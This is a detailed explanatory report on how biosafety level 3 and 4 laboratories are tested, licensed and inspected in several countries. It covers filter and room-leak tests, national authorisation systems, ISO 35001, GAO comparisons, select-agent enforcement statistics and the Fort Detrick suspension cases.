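The verification checklists that Federal Select Agent Program inspectors use have 13 items for BSL-3 and 32 for BSL-4. These counts exaggerate the difference, because 11 of the BSL-4 items merely name particular changes or problems that call for a new ventilation test, which the BSL-3 list covers in one item. The more important differences are the annual failure tests and the equipment, such as breathing air systems, that only BSL-4 laboratories have.

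| Test | US BSL-3 | US BSL-4 | Canadian CL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation under failure | Before opening | Before opening and every 365 days | At commissioning and every 10 years |
| Leaks in the room | Annual check for cracks and unsealed openings | Routine surveillance, with a pressure test as an option | Annual pressure test |
| HEPA filters | Annual, if present | Annual | Annual |

All three also require new tests after changes that could affect containment.

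### How much do two filters let through?

The Federal Select Agent Program's *BSL-3/ABSL-3 and BSL-4/ABSL-4 Verification*, another set of slides, explains how technicians test a HEPA filter. They release a fine oil mist upstream and compare its concentration on the two sides. A probe test measures the efficiency of the whole filter, which must be at least 99.97%. In a scan test, the technician moves a detector across the filter and its edges to find pinpoint leaks. The laboratory must patch or replace a filter that leaks.

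A filter that just passes lets through 0.03% of the test particles, or 0.0003 as a fraction. If a million particles reach it, 300 get through. With two such filters in series, the fraction that passes both is:

0.0003 × 0.0003 = 0.00000009

That is about one particle in 11 million. Of the original million, an average of 0.09 would get through.

The multiplication assumes that the second filter stops 99.97% of whatever the first lets through. It may stop less than that if 99.97% is an average over particles of several sizes. Filters catch some sizes better than others, and the particles that pass the first filter are likely to be of the sizes that both catch least well.

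A shared fault could matter much more. The same contractor might fit both filters badly, or damp might damage both. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault that makes each filter let through 1% of particles. In that case the pair would pass 0.01 × 0.01, or one particle in 10,000. Averaged over both possibilities, the expected fraction is:

(0.999 × 0.00000009) + (0.001 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.00000019

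The unlikely fault more than doubles the expected leakage, from about one particle in 11 million to about one in 5 million. For a well-built pair of filters, preventing shared faults may therefore be more useful than buying slightly better filters.

Technicians also need to test each filter separately. If one filter stopped nothing, the other could still remove 99.97% of the particles. The pair tested together would then meet the standard for a single filter, and staff would not know that one had failed.

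### How airtight is a BSL-4 room?

Fans normally draw air into a BSL-4 room. When they stop, only the walls keep air in, so even a small hole can let it escape. Staff also disinfect rooms with toxic gas, which must not escape into the corridor.

Engineers check a room for leaks with a pressure-decay test. They seal the room, use a fan to create a pressure difference between the inside and the outside, close the valve, and measure how quickly the difference shrinks. It shrinks faster in a leakier room. A Canadian CL4 laboratory passes if it loses no more than 50% of its maximum operational pressure over 20 minutes in two consecutive tests.

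*Room Integrity Testing* (2020), by the engineering firm Merrick, compares test pressures of up to 500 pascals. If a room's maximum operational pressure is 500 pascals, the room must still have a pressure difference of at least 250 pascals after 20 minutes. If the difference falls to 280 pascals in the first test and 240 in the second, losses of 44% and 52%, the room fails the second test. The engineers must then find the leak and restart the testing.

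The amount of air involved is small. Atmospheric pressure is about 101,325 pascals, so in a room of 100 cubic metres at a steady temperature, a change of 250 pascals corresponds to:

100 × 250 / 101,325 ≈ 0.25 cubic metres

Under the Canadian limit, the room can leak about 250 litres in 20 minutes, or 12 litres a minute on average. Two other limits are far looser. Merrick typically specifies 2% of the room's volume per minute at 500 pascals, which in this room would be 2,000 litres a minute. It also cites a German guideline that sets the limit by surface area, which would allow about 280 litres a minute at 250 pascals if the room were 5 metres by 5 metres and 4 metres high.

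Leakage figures like these mean little without the test pressure, because the same hole leaks more at higher pressure. Merrick had to convert the various limits to a common pressure of 250 pascals to compare them. Anyone told that a laboratory "passed its leak test" would need to know both the allowed leakage and the test pressure to judge the result.

Temperature changes can also distort the test. Warming a sealed room by one degree Celsius raises the pressure inside by about 350 pascals, which is more than the permitted loss. If the engineers have drawn air out of the room, slight warming will look like a leak, and slight cooling can hide a real one, so they have to keep the temperature steady or correct for it. Requiring two consecutive passes gives some further protection against a lucky result.

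### What a laboratory can pass and still get wrong

A BSL-4 laboratory that passes these tests has good evidence that its rooms, filters and alarms work, and that its airflow withstands the loss of a fan or the power. The evidence is weaker for untested failures. For example, the American policy does not specifically require a test of a fan breaking down during the switch to backup power. The tests also show the laboratory's condition only on the day they are done. A door seal can split the following week, so the policy requires routine surveillance of the containment boundary as well as annual checks.

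The tests reveal much less about the staff, so even perfect results would not rule out human error. The American policy refers to "operational procedures", but nearly everything it tells laboratories to verify is equipment. An engineer can confirm that a chemical shower delivers the right concentration of disinfectant for the right time, but a tired worker may still leave before the cycle ends.

The tests also do little to prevent theft by insiders. Canadian laboratories must check that a correct card or code opens the door and that an incorrect one does not. This may keep out a stranger, but a thief on the staff would have a valid card. Laboratories also send live samples to one another, so workers can take out a sealed container after disinfecting its surface, and a thief could take out a stolen sample the same way. To detect such thefts, the Public Health Agency of Canada requires laboratories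 to keep an inventory of their Risk Group 3 and 4 pathogens that would reveal a missing sample in good time.

Finally, engineers can verify a laboratory without knowing much about the experiments planned for it, because the air pressures would be the same whether the staff were testing a vaccine or trying to make a virus spread more easily between people. Even if the building passes every test, someone else has to decide whether the second experiment is worth the risk.

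## Who authorises high-containment laboratories in different countries

Even a laboratory that passes every test needs permission to work with a dangerous pathogen from someone who can refuse it, and countries differ over who that is. Their systems can be compared by what brings a laboratory under oversight (its building, the organisms it holds, or its funding), who checks it, what document it receives, and who can take that document away.

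| System | Trigger | Who checks | Document | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US select-agent rules | Holding a listed pathogen or toxin | CDC or the Department of Agriculture | Certificate of registration | The same agency |
| US rules for NIH-funded institutions | NIH money for research with recombinant DNA | The institution's biosafety committee, and NIH for some experiments | Approval of a project | The committee, while NIH can cut funding |
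| Canada | Work with a human pathogen in Risk Groups 2 to 4 | Public Health Agency of Canada | Licence | The health minister |
| China | Running a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory, and then each kind of high-risk work | The national accreditation body, then health or agriculture authorities | Accreditation certificate, then approval of the work | Whoever issued it |
| Australia, for genetically modified organisms | Work that needs a high-containment facility | Gene Technology Regulator | Certificate for the facility | The regulator |

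The trigger probably matters most. If a laboratory falls outside it, the other three questions never come up.

### The United States: the agent or the money

No US federal law requires a licence to run a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory as such, and BMBL is only advice. Federal control begins when a laboratory obtains certain organisms or accepts certain funds.

The control on organisms grew out of fears about terrorism. Congress first regulated transfers of dangerous pathogens in 1996, after a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by mail order. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which extended control to possession and is the legal basis of the select-agent regulations. The Department of Health and Human Services, through CDC, and the Department of Agriculture decide which pathogens and toxins to list.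 The factors GAO says they weigh are much the same as those behind the risk groups.

This history helps to explain why registration depends on the agent. A thief would want the organism whatever kind of room it was in. Tuberculosis kills far more people than tularaemia, but it develops slowly and would make a poor weapon. Its absence therefore makes sense for a list meant to stop terrorists, but less sense for one meant to prevent laboratory accidents.

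A registered laboratory has duties that an unregistered one does not. It must submit a biosafety plan when it registers and when it renews, and hold yearly drills to test the plan. It must inspect its registered rooms every year and allow unannounced federal inspections. It may generally send a select agent only to another registered party, and only after the government has authorised the transfer. If a worker is exposed, or an agent is lost, stolen or released, the laboratory must tell the government immediately. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture can suspend or revoke a registration.

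The second kind of control comes with research funding. If an institution receives any NIH funding for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA, it must follow the NIH Guidelines in all such research, including projects NIH does not fund. The institution registers its biosafety committee with NIH, and the committee reviews the projects. NIH approves only certain experiments and does not license buildings.

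Neither control covers all BSL-3 work. The table applies the rules to four hypothetical BSL-3 laboratories. The last column shows what would apply under a policy that NIH proposed in August 2026.

| Laboratory | Select-agent registration? | Current NIH Guidelines? | Proposed NIH policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH-funded university, natural *F. tularensis* | Yes | No | Yes |
| NIH-funded university, genetically modified tuberculosis bacteria | No | Yes | Yes |
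| NIH-funded university, natural tuberculosis bacteria | No | No | Yes |
| Company without NIH funding, any tuberculosis bacteria | No | No | No |

The company may still need a CDC permit to import its bacteria, and it has ordinary duties to its employees. It may well follow BMBL too, since insurers and customers can require it. But it could open and run a BSL-3 laboratory without registering it with either programme.

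### NIH's proposed replacement

NIH wants to close part of this gap. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, contains a draft policy that would replace the NIH Guidelines. The policy would cover all biomedical laboratory research with "biohazards" that may endanger human health, including natural pathogens, toxins, prions, and genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants. It would apply to every institution that receives any NIH funding, including for projects that NIH does not support.

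Before doing such research, an institution would need NIH's approval of a Biosafety Assurance, a written commitment to comply with the policy. Approval would last up to four years, and NIH could restrict or withdraw it. The assurance would name the people responsible for biosafety, link to the institution's procedures, and state whether the institution does research at BSL-3 or BSL-4. NIH would then learn which of the institutions it funds have such laboratories.

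An assurance would still fall short of a laboratory licence, and the institution would do most of the checking itself. An assurance covers a whole institution, and its listed contents do not include ventilation tests or other building measurements, although NIH could ask for more. The biosafety committee would judge whether the facilities suit each project, and its approval would last no more than three years. Institutions with BSL-3 or BSL-4 research would have to appoint a biosafety officer to inspect the laboratories periodically.

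The draft changes incident reporting more sharply. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page sets out the current duties for work under the Guidelines. Institutions must report significant problems within 30 days, and some accidents immediately, including any that may have exposed someone at BSL-3 or BSL-4. Under the draft, they would notify NIH within 24 hours of:

- a confirmed or possible laboratory-acquired infection
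- a loss of containment that could put the community at risk
- any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4
- an exposure at BSL-2 that needs treatment specific to the organism
- a breach of the rules, such as starting work without the committee's approval.

A full report would follow within 30 days. At BSL-3 and BSL-4, equipment failures that might have released something must also be reported to NIH, even if, for example, an exhaust fan failed and the spare took over.

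At present, the public can request incident reports under freedom of information law. According to a comparison table from NIH (2026), institutions would have to post every report on a public website, including those about minor incidents that they need not send to NIH. They could also report near misses confidentially to a new national data centre, and NIH would not use these reports for enforcement unless an infection or a release into the environment had occurred. Publicity puts pressure on careless institutions but may also discourage staff from reporting, and the data centre seems to be an attempt to recover some of the information lost as a result.

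The draft would loosen control over low-risk research. One or a few members could approve certain projects on behalf of the whole committee, which the current Guidelines forbid. The committee could also lower the containment for Risk Group 2 organisms without asking NIH. For Risk Groups 3 and 4, NIH would decide the first request of each kind and publish its decision, which other committees could then rely on.

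Two groups had pressed NIH for different changes before the draft appeared. ABSA International (2026), which represents biosafety professionals, wanted fewer duplicate and inconsistent requirements. Biosafety Now, a campaign group, wanted legally binding rules that apply to everyone, according to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026). NIH can't meet all of Biosafety Now's demands alone, because it can attach conditions to its grants but only Congress can extend them to a company that takes no federal money. NIH in effect concedes this in its request for comment, where it asks how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions outside the policy.

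Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH did not appear to have published a final version by November. The policy would take effect six months after the final version, so the existing Guidelines will remain in force until at least spring 2027.

### A separate decision about the experiment

Whether an especially dangerous experiment should go ahead at all is a separate question, and the US government has changed its answer several times. GAO lists policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017 on research that others could misuse or that might create a pandemic pathogen. A unified policy followed in 2024, but the Department of Health and Human Services never implemented it, because a presidential order of May 2025 called for its revision or replacement.

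The replacement came in July 2026 and ends federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service. Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories are broad enough to hamper the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for investing in facilities and training so that scientists can do the work safely.

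The disagreement is about what containment can achieve. Segal's position assumes that a good enough laboratory makes the research acceptable, while the policy is based on the view that the risk of some experiments outweighs the benefit in any laboratory.

A single review board will serve all federal agencies, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. The policy again covers only federally supported research and leaves privately funded work to an interagency group that will "explore" further rules.

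### Canada: a licence for the pathogen

Canada's system is closer to what most people probably mean by an "approved" laboratory. Under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, anyone who wants to grow, keep or otherwise work with a human pathogen in Risk Groups 2 to 4 needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, with some exceptions. This applies regardless of who funds the work, so the privately funded tuberculosis laboratory that neither American programme covers would need a Canadian licence.

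The pathogen still determines whether a licence is needed, but the licence ties the pathogen to the building where it is handled. To work with a Risk Group 4 virus, an applicant generally has to show that its laboratory meets the CL4 requirements, including the airtightness and ventilation tests. The health minister can suspend or revoke the licence.

A new laboratory in Saskatoon was partway through this process on 24 September 2026 and was not yet operating. The Vaccine and Infectious Disease Organization (VIDO), a research institute at the University of Saskatchewan, is adding CL4 facilities that will be the only ones in Canada outside government. VIDO's *Containment Level 4 in Saskatoon* (2026), written for the institute's neighbours, explains that no CL4 research can begin until the facilities meet the federal requirements.

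VIDO has to satisfy several sets of requirements:

1. The building, its equipment and the staff's procedures must meet the Canadian Biosafety Standard.
2. Its security must meet a new Biosecurity Addendum to that standard.
3. The Public Health Agency of Canada oversees its work with human pathogens.
4. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency oversees its work with animal pathogens.

VIDO must still meet all of these requirements despite its long experience at lower containment levels. Residents can raise concerns through a Community Liaison Committee, but the committee has no power over the licence.

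In Saskatoon, the regulator and the operator are different organisations. But the regulator, the Public Health Agency of Canada, also runs a CL4 laboratory in Winnipeg, where it has an interest in both roles. Any country with only one or two maximum-containment laboratories may face this problem, because most of the people who understand them well enough to regulate them have worked in one.

### China: accreditation, then approval

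China's system is the closest of these to "BSL accreditation" in the strict sense. The State Council, China's cabinet, made national accreditation compulsory for BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in its 2004 regulations on laboratories that handle disease-causing microbes. The China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment (CNAS), which also accredits ordinary testing laboratories, assesses each laboratory against a national biosafety standard and issues a certificate that lasts five years.

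A laboratory with a certificate still needs approval from health or agriculture authorities at provincial level or above for the particular work it plans to do with a highly pathogenic organism. A BSL-4 laboratory could therefore hold a valid certificate and not be allowed to work with Ebola virus.

This arrangement separates two judgements that other systems tend to merge. Engineers and biosafety specialists can assess whether a laboratory is fit for dangerous work in general. Whether it should do a particular piece of work depends on what the work is for, and that is partly a political question. The risk of dividing the decision is that each authority may assume the other has checked something that neither has, such as a new procedure that puts more strain on the building than the accreditors expected.

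The rules have changed since 2004. Garbuglia and colleagues note updates between 2016 and 2018 that dealt especially with staff safety, and a national Biosecurity Law came into force in 2021. Chinese officials told GAO that two of the country's main documents had been revised again before March 2025. Details such as the five-year term may therefore have changed.

In the published documents it examined, GAO found no security checks on the people who handle the most dangerous agents. The United States requires these checks but, unlike the other country, has no compulsory accreditation.

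### Britain and Australia

British law divides the authorisation of high-containment laboratories by the kind of harm. To protect workers, the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations require employers to notify HSE before first using an agent from Hazard Groups 2 to 4. A laboratory needs a licence under the Specified Animal Pathogens Order to work with pathogens that cause serious animal diseases such as foot-and-mouth. Separate rules cover genetic modification, so one building may come under three sets of rules, depending on what it stores.

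Australia certifies laboratory facilities mainly for genetic modification work. The Gene Technology Regulator certifies them at PC3 and PC4, the "physical containment" levels that correspond roughly to BSL-3 and BSL-4. A separate national scheme registers organisations that hold security-sensitive pathogens and toxins. State and territory governments also have their own biosecurity powers.

Countries also differ in how long a licence lasts. Garbuglia and colleagues cite earlier research that found one-year licences in the Philippines, three-year licences in Australia and permanent ones in Germany and Luxembourg. A laboratory whose licence expires has to show periodically that it still qualifies. If the licence is permanent, the regulator has to notice a problem and then justify acting on it.

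### What ISO 35001 certifies

A laboratory in any of these countries can adopt ISO 35001, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in 2019. It covers biorisk management, meaning how an organisation controls both accidents and deliberate misuse.

ISO 35001 uses the plan-do-check-act cycle from general quality management. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, a laboratory must identify its hazards, score the risks, decide how to control them, and verify that the controls worked. It must keep a register of incidents, whether a person or a machine caused them. Before it introduces a new pathogen, it must review its procedures, inform all staff, and train them where necessary. It must also monitor outside contractors, such as the firm that services its autoclaves.

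Some clauses cover things that engineering tests miss. The standard calls for laboratories to watch for weak signals, such as equipment that keeps developing the same small fault, and for checks on staff reliability to address insider threats. Its requirement for continuous training addresses a real cause of accidents, since Garbuglia and colleagues attribute many laboratory infections to poor training.

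But the certificate covers the management system. An auditor can ask whether the laboratory has a schedule for replacing its HEPA filters, whether staff followed it and what they did when a filter failed. The auditor does not scan the filter for leaks. A laboratory might therefore pass because it is well organised, even if its building is badly designed, or fail because of chaotic records when the building is sound.

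The standard does not fix a biosafety level for each organism either, so certified laboratories in two countries may handle the same virus at different levels. Garbuglia and colleagues report that, for diagnostic work on the tick-borne Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus, France, Germany, Italy and Britain recommend BSL-4, the United States and South Africa allow BSL-3, and Bulgaria, Turkey and Serbia recommend BSL-2.

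Few laboratories seem to have adopted the standard, and it is not yet widely used in several European countries. Governments generally do not require certification before they authorise a laboratory, so laboratories that seek it must do so for their own reasons, perhaps to reassure funders or partners.

### Who checks the certifier?

A certificate is worth little if anyone can sell one. For ISO standards in general, the answer is a chain in which each organisation checks the one below it. For a laboratory in Italy, the chain would look like this:

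1. ISO publishes the standard, ISO 35001. It does not certify anyone itself.
2. A certification body, often a private company, audits the laboratory and issues the certificate.
3. Accredia, Italy's national accreditation body, assesses whether the certification body is competent and impartial.
4. An international association of accreditation bodies coordinates their work, so that people in other countries have reason to trust Accredia's judgement.

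Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011. European Union law requires each member state to designate a single national accreditation body, which prevents certifiers from choosing a more lenient one at home. Britain has the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, Canada has the Standards Council of Canada, and China has CNAS.

Until the end of 2025, two associations were at the top of the chain, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation for laboratories and the International Accreditation Forum for certification bodies. On 1 January 2026, a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over and combined their work.

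Garbuglia and colleagues found that some European countries have no accredited body able to audit a laboratory against ISO 35001. A laboratory in one of these countries could follow the standard faithfully and still have no qualified domestic auditor to confirm it.

The chain also has legal force only if a government makes certification a condition of its licence. China's arrangement is stronger because the state made accreditation by a body of this kind compulsory.

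Garbuglia and colleagues argue that no certification scheme has the authority to verify a laboratory's structural integrity or examine in detail what it does. They suggest going further, with an independent international body similar in concept to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would assess laboratories' buildings, their activities and whether they have enough money for maintenance. Garbuglia and colleagues did not consult national authorities or analyse each country's licensing law in detail, so their case is better evidence that the certificates have gaps than that national regulators have failed to fill them. They also do not explain why governments would let foreign inspectors into laboratories that some governments regard as part of their defences.

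### How similar are the rules on paper?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published the most systematic recent comparison of national rules in February 2026. It used the manual Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) to identify ten components of American biosafety and biosecurity, including risk assessment, training, emergency response and inventory management. It then looked for similar language in the public documents of ten G20 members, including the European Union and the African Union.

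| G20 member | Comparable | Somewhat comparable | Not comparable or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| European Union | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| India | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Mexico | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| South Africa | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| African Union | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The United States has extra precautions for the most dangerous agents and research, and GAO compared other members' documents with these under nine of the components. Canada's documents were comparable on seven of the nine, and Australia's and China's on six each. No other member's documents were comparable on most of them, though GAO warns that some governments may keep such documents secret.

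GAO's table measures how closely each country's rules resemble American documents, so it is not a ranking of safety. A country gets no credit for a good rule that the United States lacks. China's compulsory accreditation, for instance, does not correspond to any of the ten components. GAO also made no distinction between requirements and recommendations, so a binding law could earn the same score as voluntary guidance. That was probably unavoidable, since the American text it used for the ten components is itself only advice.

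Japan's row shows how misleading the scores can be, since a country that scores zero may still have careful laboratories. GAO excluded two Japanese documents because they apply only to genetically modified organisms, but officials told GAO that research institutes generally take them into account for other organisms too. Some Japanese universities also publish their own biosafety manuals, and Japan has guidelines for high-risk agents, which GAO considered separately.

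Treating a high score as proof of safe practice is the more dangerous error. GAO did not assess whether any country implements or enforces its documents, and it acknowledges that a member with comparable documents might not apply them in practice. Canada's perfect score is evidence of what its laboratories are supposed to do, and checking whether they do it requires visiting them.

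## What inspections find, what they enforce, and whether they prevent accidents

The US Federal Select Agent Program publishes its checklists, deadlines and some results, so outsiders can follow an inspection in some detail. It is harder to tell whether inspections make accidents less likely, which matters to anyone who wants to copy the system for AI.

### One inspection, from notice to closure

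The university with the *F. tularensis* laboratory must renew its registration at least every three years. A renewal inspection is the fullest kind, covering every registered room and all the relevant records. The inspectors announce it in advance, but the university might hear about some other visits only the day before or the same morning.

The inspectors deal mainly with the university's responsible official, the employee who is accountable for its compliance with the select-agent rules. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Preparing for a Successful Inspection Experience* (2022), the official receives possible dates three to six months before the inspection, hears from the lead inspector four to six weeks before, and uploads records about three weeks before. The inspectors may do some of the inspection by video before anyone travels.

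The inspectors also prepare by reading the registration, the university's safety and security plans, records of its past transfers of select agents, and its previous inspection reports. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspections Planning and Logistics* (2018), they may also look up the scientists' NIH funding and publications. If a paper describes infected mice and the registration mentions only cell cultures, they will know to ask about the mice when they arrive.

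Inspectors work from standard checklists. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Preparing for Inspection* has 37 that anyone can download, including separate ones for BSL-3 rooms, BSL-4 suits, security, training and records. The university can use the same lists beforehand, and it has to inspect itself every year. Knowing the questions in advance is harmless when the answer is an airflow reading, but it could make an interview less revealing.

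The visit lasts between one day and two weeks. It usually starts with a tour of the laboratory and storage areas, during which inspectors compare the stored samples with the inventory and look at the ventilation plant and security. Most of the record checks and interviews come later. If there are too many records to read, the lead inspector can ask for a selection, such as door-entry logs for particular months or records of the last two times someone opened the inventory.

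The lead inspector arranges interviews in advance, and the responsible official checks that the people are available and relevant. Inspectors ask for the most knowledgeable person on each subject, which saves time but means they hear mainly from people who know the right answers. The university's first choice is unlikely to be a worker who tends to skip steps when tired. Inspectors can also speak to support staff, and they try to talk to people during the walk-through.

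After the visit, the process runs to a series of deadlines:

1. If the inspectors found something urgent, the program tells the university within 10 business days.
2. It sends the full inspection report within 30 business days.
3. The university has 14 business days to dispute a finding.
4. It has 30 business days to respond to the report, with evidence of what it has corrected. For a leaking filter, this might be a certificate for the replacement.
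5. The program reviews the response, and inspectors can check the corrections on a later visit.

In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program took an average of 19 business days to issue a final report, and it issued 88% of them by its own deadline. Of the 20 late reports, 19 were late because a lapse in government funding limited the program's staff and operations from 1 October to 12 November.

### From a finding to a penalty

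Inspectors call a breach of the regulations a "departure". The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* divides departures into three levels:

| Severity | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | An immediate threat, or a sign that the whole system needs improvement | Giving an unapproved person access to a select agent; sending an agent elsewhere without authorisation |
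| Moderate | A potential threat, likely to affect safety or security if nobody corrects it | Ignoring the procedure for putting on and taking off protective equipment; a false ceiling that an intruder could get past without special tools |
| Low | Unlikely to be an immediate threat, but below good practice | Not holding the annual drill; copying errors in the inventory |

Most departures from the rules lead only to a request to correct them. A laboratory with many or repeated departures can agree to a corrective action plan with a timetable and progress reports. If it declines, it has 30 days to correct every departure or risk losing its registration.

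The program can order "immediate action" when a serious danger has a limited cause. The order may stop work in one room, with one agent or by one scientist. The program's examples of such dangers include a BSL-3 laboratory without inward airflow and a wastewater decontamination system that does not work.

Suspension stops all select-agent work at an organisation, although the organisation may keep its samples in secure storage. The program reserves suspension for imminent dangers to safety or security. It can revoke the registration of an organisation that is unwilling or unable to follow the rules. It can also refer cases to other agencies for fines, and to the FBI if it suspects a crime.

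### How often the program uses these powers

The latest full-year figures from the Federal Select Agent Program are for 2024:

| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| Organisations approved for BSL-3 or ABSL-3 work | 181 |
| Organisations approved for BSL-4 or ABSL-4 work | 8 |
| People approved for access to select agents | 8,902 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Organisations that started a corrective action plan | 1 |
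| Organisations referred for possible fines | 1 |
| Suspensions | 0 |
| Revocations | 0 |

Inspectors visit some organisations more often than others. In its half of the program, CDC gives each organisation a complexity score based on factors such as its size, agents, animal work and compliance record. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, inspectors are likely to visit an organisation that scores 100 or more every year, and one that scores below 100 once between renewals. BSL-4 laboratories are inspected annually.

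According to its published figures, the program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, seven of them for visits in 2024, and 12 more were pending at the end of the year. These figures suggest about 169 inspections in 2025, down from 196. Inspectors found two problems serious enough for an immediate action notice.

The program takes the small number of compliance problems in 2024 as evidence that most registered organisations follow the rules. That may well be true, but the number would also be small if inspectors missed problems or were reluctant to punish them. The annual report gives totals for penalties and referrals, but not for serious, moderate and low departures from the rules, so readers can't tell whether a typical visit ends with one minor finding or twenty.

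### The 2019 suspension at Fort Detrick

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), at Fort Detrick in Maryland, has the Defense Department's only BSL-4 laboratory. In May 2018 a flood disabled the base's steam sterilisation plant, which treated the institute's wastewater. The institute switched to a chemical system.

Switching to chemical treatment meant the institute had to change its infrastructure, procedures and work practices, Army Times reported in *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine* (2019). Chemical treatment works only if staff use the right dose for long enough.

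CDC found the problems when it inspected the institute in June 2019. Maryland Matters, citing a local newspaper, reported that the wastewater system did not meet the program's standards, that staff had not followed local procedures, and that workers in the containment laboratories had not received periodic recertification training. CDC described some of the violations as "serious" in documents that ABC7 later obtained.

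The program suspended the institute's registration from 18 July. In November, CDC allowed some work to resume if both CDC and Army leaders approved each set of studies. CDC restored the full registration on 27 March 2020, after another site visit. Select-agent work stopped completely for about four months and remained restricted for another four.

The U.S. Army (2020) maintained that employees, the public and the environment had never been at risk, and that no infectious agents had been detected outside the containment areas. The claim of no risk is hard to reconcile with a penalty meant for imminent danger, and the absence of an escape is weak evidence of safety.

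The case suggests that inspectors can find a serious fault before it is known to have hurt anyone, and that CDC was willing to stop work at an important military laboratory. But the suspension came 14 months after the steam plant failed, and it covered only select agents. Research on SARS-CoV-2 continued because the virus was not on the select agent list, although a weakness in wastewater treatment or staff training could affect work on unlisted viruses too.

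### The 2025 stand-down on the same base

Fort Detrick also houses the Integrated Research Facility, an NIH BSL-4 laboratory. The facility stopped research on 29 April 2025 in what the Department of Health and Human Services, the parent of both NIH and CDC, called a "safety stand-down".

The reported cause was that contract staff had compromised safety protocols. A press release from Maryland lawmakers, on Capitol Releases, also mentions reports of a potential exposure to Ebola virus. A health department official confirmed the pause to Fox News, which also cited an unnamed source who described repeated safety incidents going back to the previous administration.

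The problem seems to have come to light within NIH or its parent department rather than through a select-agent inspection. The laboratory's owner ordered it to stop, which an employer can do without proving a breach of the regulations, whereas at the Army's institute a regulator suspended a registration.

It is unclear how long the stand-down lasted. In a letter of 18 March 2026, published by Senator Van Hollen's office (2026), three members of Congress treated it as over but asked when NIH had officially lifted it. They also asked what the FBI had found, since the health secretary had mentioned an FBI investigation in testimony the previous May. That month the local radio station WFMD still described the laboratory as largely inactive. A representative of the facility attended a meeting of NIH's biosafety committee as a guest in June, according to minutes from NIH (2026), so the facility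 may have been preparing or continuing research.

| | Army institute, 2019 | NIH facility, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Wastewater treatment, procedures and training | Reported misconduct by contract staff |
| Who found it | CDC inspectors | Apparently NIH or its parent department |
| Power used | Suspension of select-agent registration | Order from the laboratory's owner |
| Complete stop | About four months | Length not announced |
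| Outcome | Full registration restored after eight months | Stand-down apparently lifted, but laboratory largely inactive almost 11 months after it began |

An owner can act quickly, and on suspicions that might not justify a suspension, but it can also leave the public unsure what went wrong and what has changed. In this case, other decisions make the outcome even harder to interpret. NIH moved the facility to a different division, and lawmakers cited reports that its parent institute was giving lower priority to biodefence. If the laboratory stayed idle, budgets and research priorities may have been as much the reason as safety.

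### Inspectors who work for the owner

CDC and the Department of Agriculture both own laboratories that their joint program inspects. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) concluded that the program was therefore not structurally independent of those laboratories. The program also had not assessed the resulting risks or whether its safeguards against conflicts of interest worked.

The Department of Agriculture already led inspections of CDC's own laboratories, which is better than having CDC officials inspect their colleagues. But the two agencies run the program together and need each other's cooperation, so they may hesitate to embarrass each other. GAO pointed to Britain as an alternative, where HSE, an agency separate from the laboratories, inspects them.

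GAO recommended that the two existing agencies regularly assess the risks of the arrangement and act on what they found. It did not insist on a new agency. It also criticised the lack of joint planning. CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* lists a strategic plan that the program released in November 2018. The complexity scores partly address GAO's concern that inspections might not concentrate on the riskiest work.

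In 2024 the program was still split between CDC and the Department of Agriculture. The conflict of interest matters most at the highest level of containment, because the federal government ran five of the eight organisations registered for BSL-4 work. Not all five belonged to the two departments that run the program, but an inspector who recommended suspending one would still be asking one part of the government to stop another.

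### Do inspected laboratories have fewer accidents?

The program reports that, since it began in 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the general public. This encouraging record depends on what counts as a select agent. It excludes a researcher who died of plague in 2009, because the select-agent rules did not cover the weakened strain involved.

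Exposures are much more common than deaths. In 2024 the program received 273 reports of "releases", a category that includes needle sticks, animal bites and spills outside a safety cabinet. It judged that 231 of them had exposed someone at work, but none caused illness.

Registered laboratories submitted 83 of the 273 reports, and unregistered ones submitted the other 190. Unregistered laboratories accounted for an even larger share of the people who received medical monitoring or treatment, 876 of 945. These counts alone don't prove that registration works.

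Comparing registered and unregistered laboratories doesn't show whether registration prevents accidents, because the two groups do different work. Unregistered laboratories are often hospital or public health laboratories that test patients' samples. By the time they identify the organism, several people may have handled it on an open bench. Staff at a registered laboratory usually know which organism they are handling and prepare accordingly. The figures also omit how many samples each group handled, so nobody can calculate a rate.

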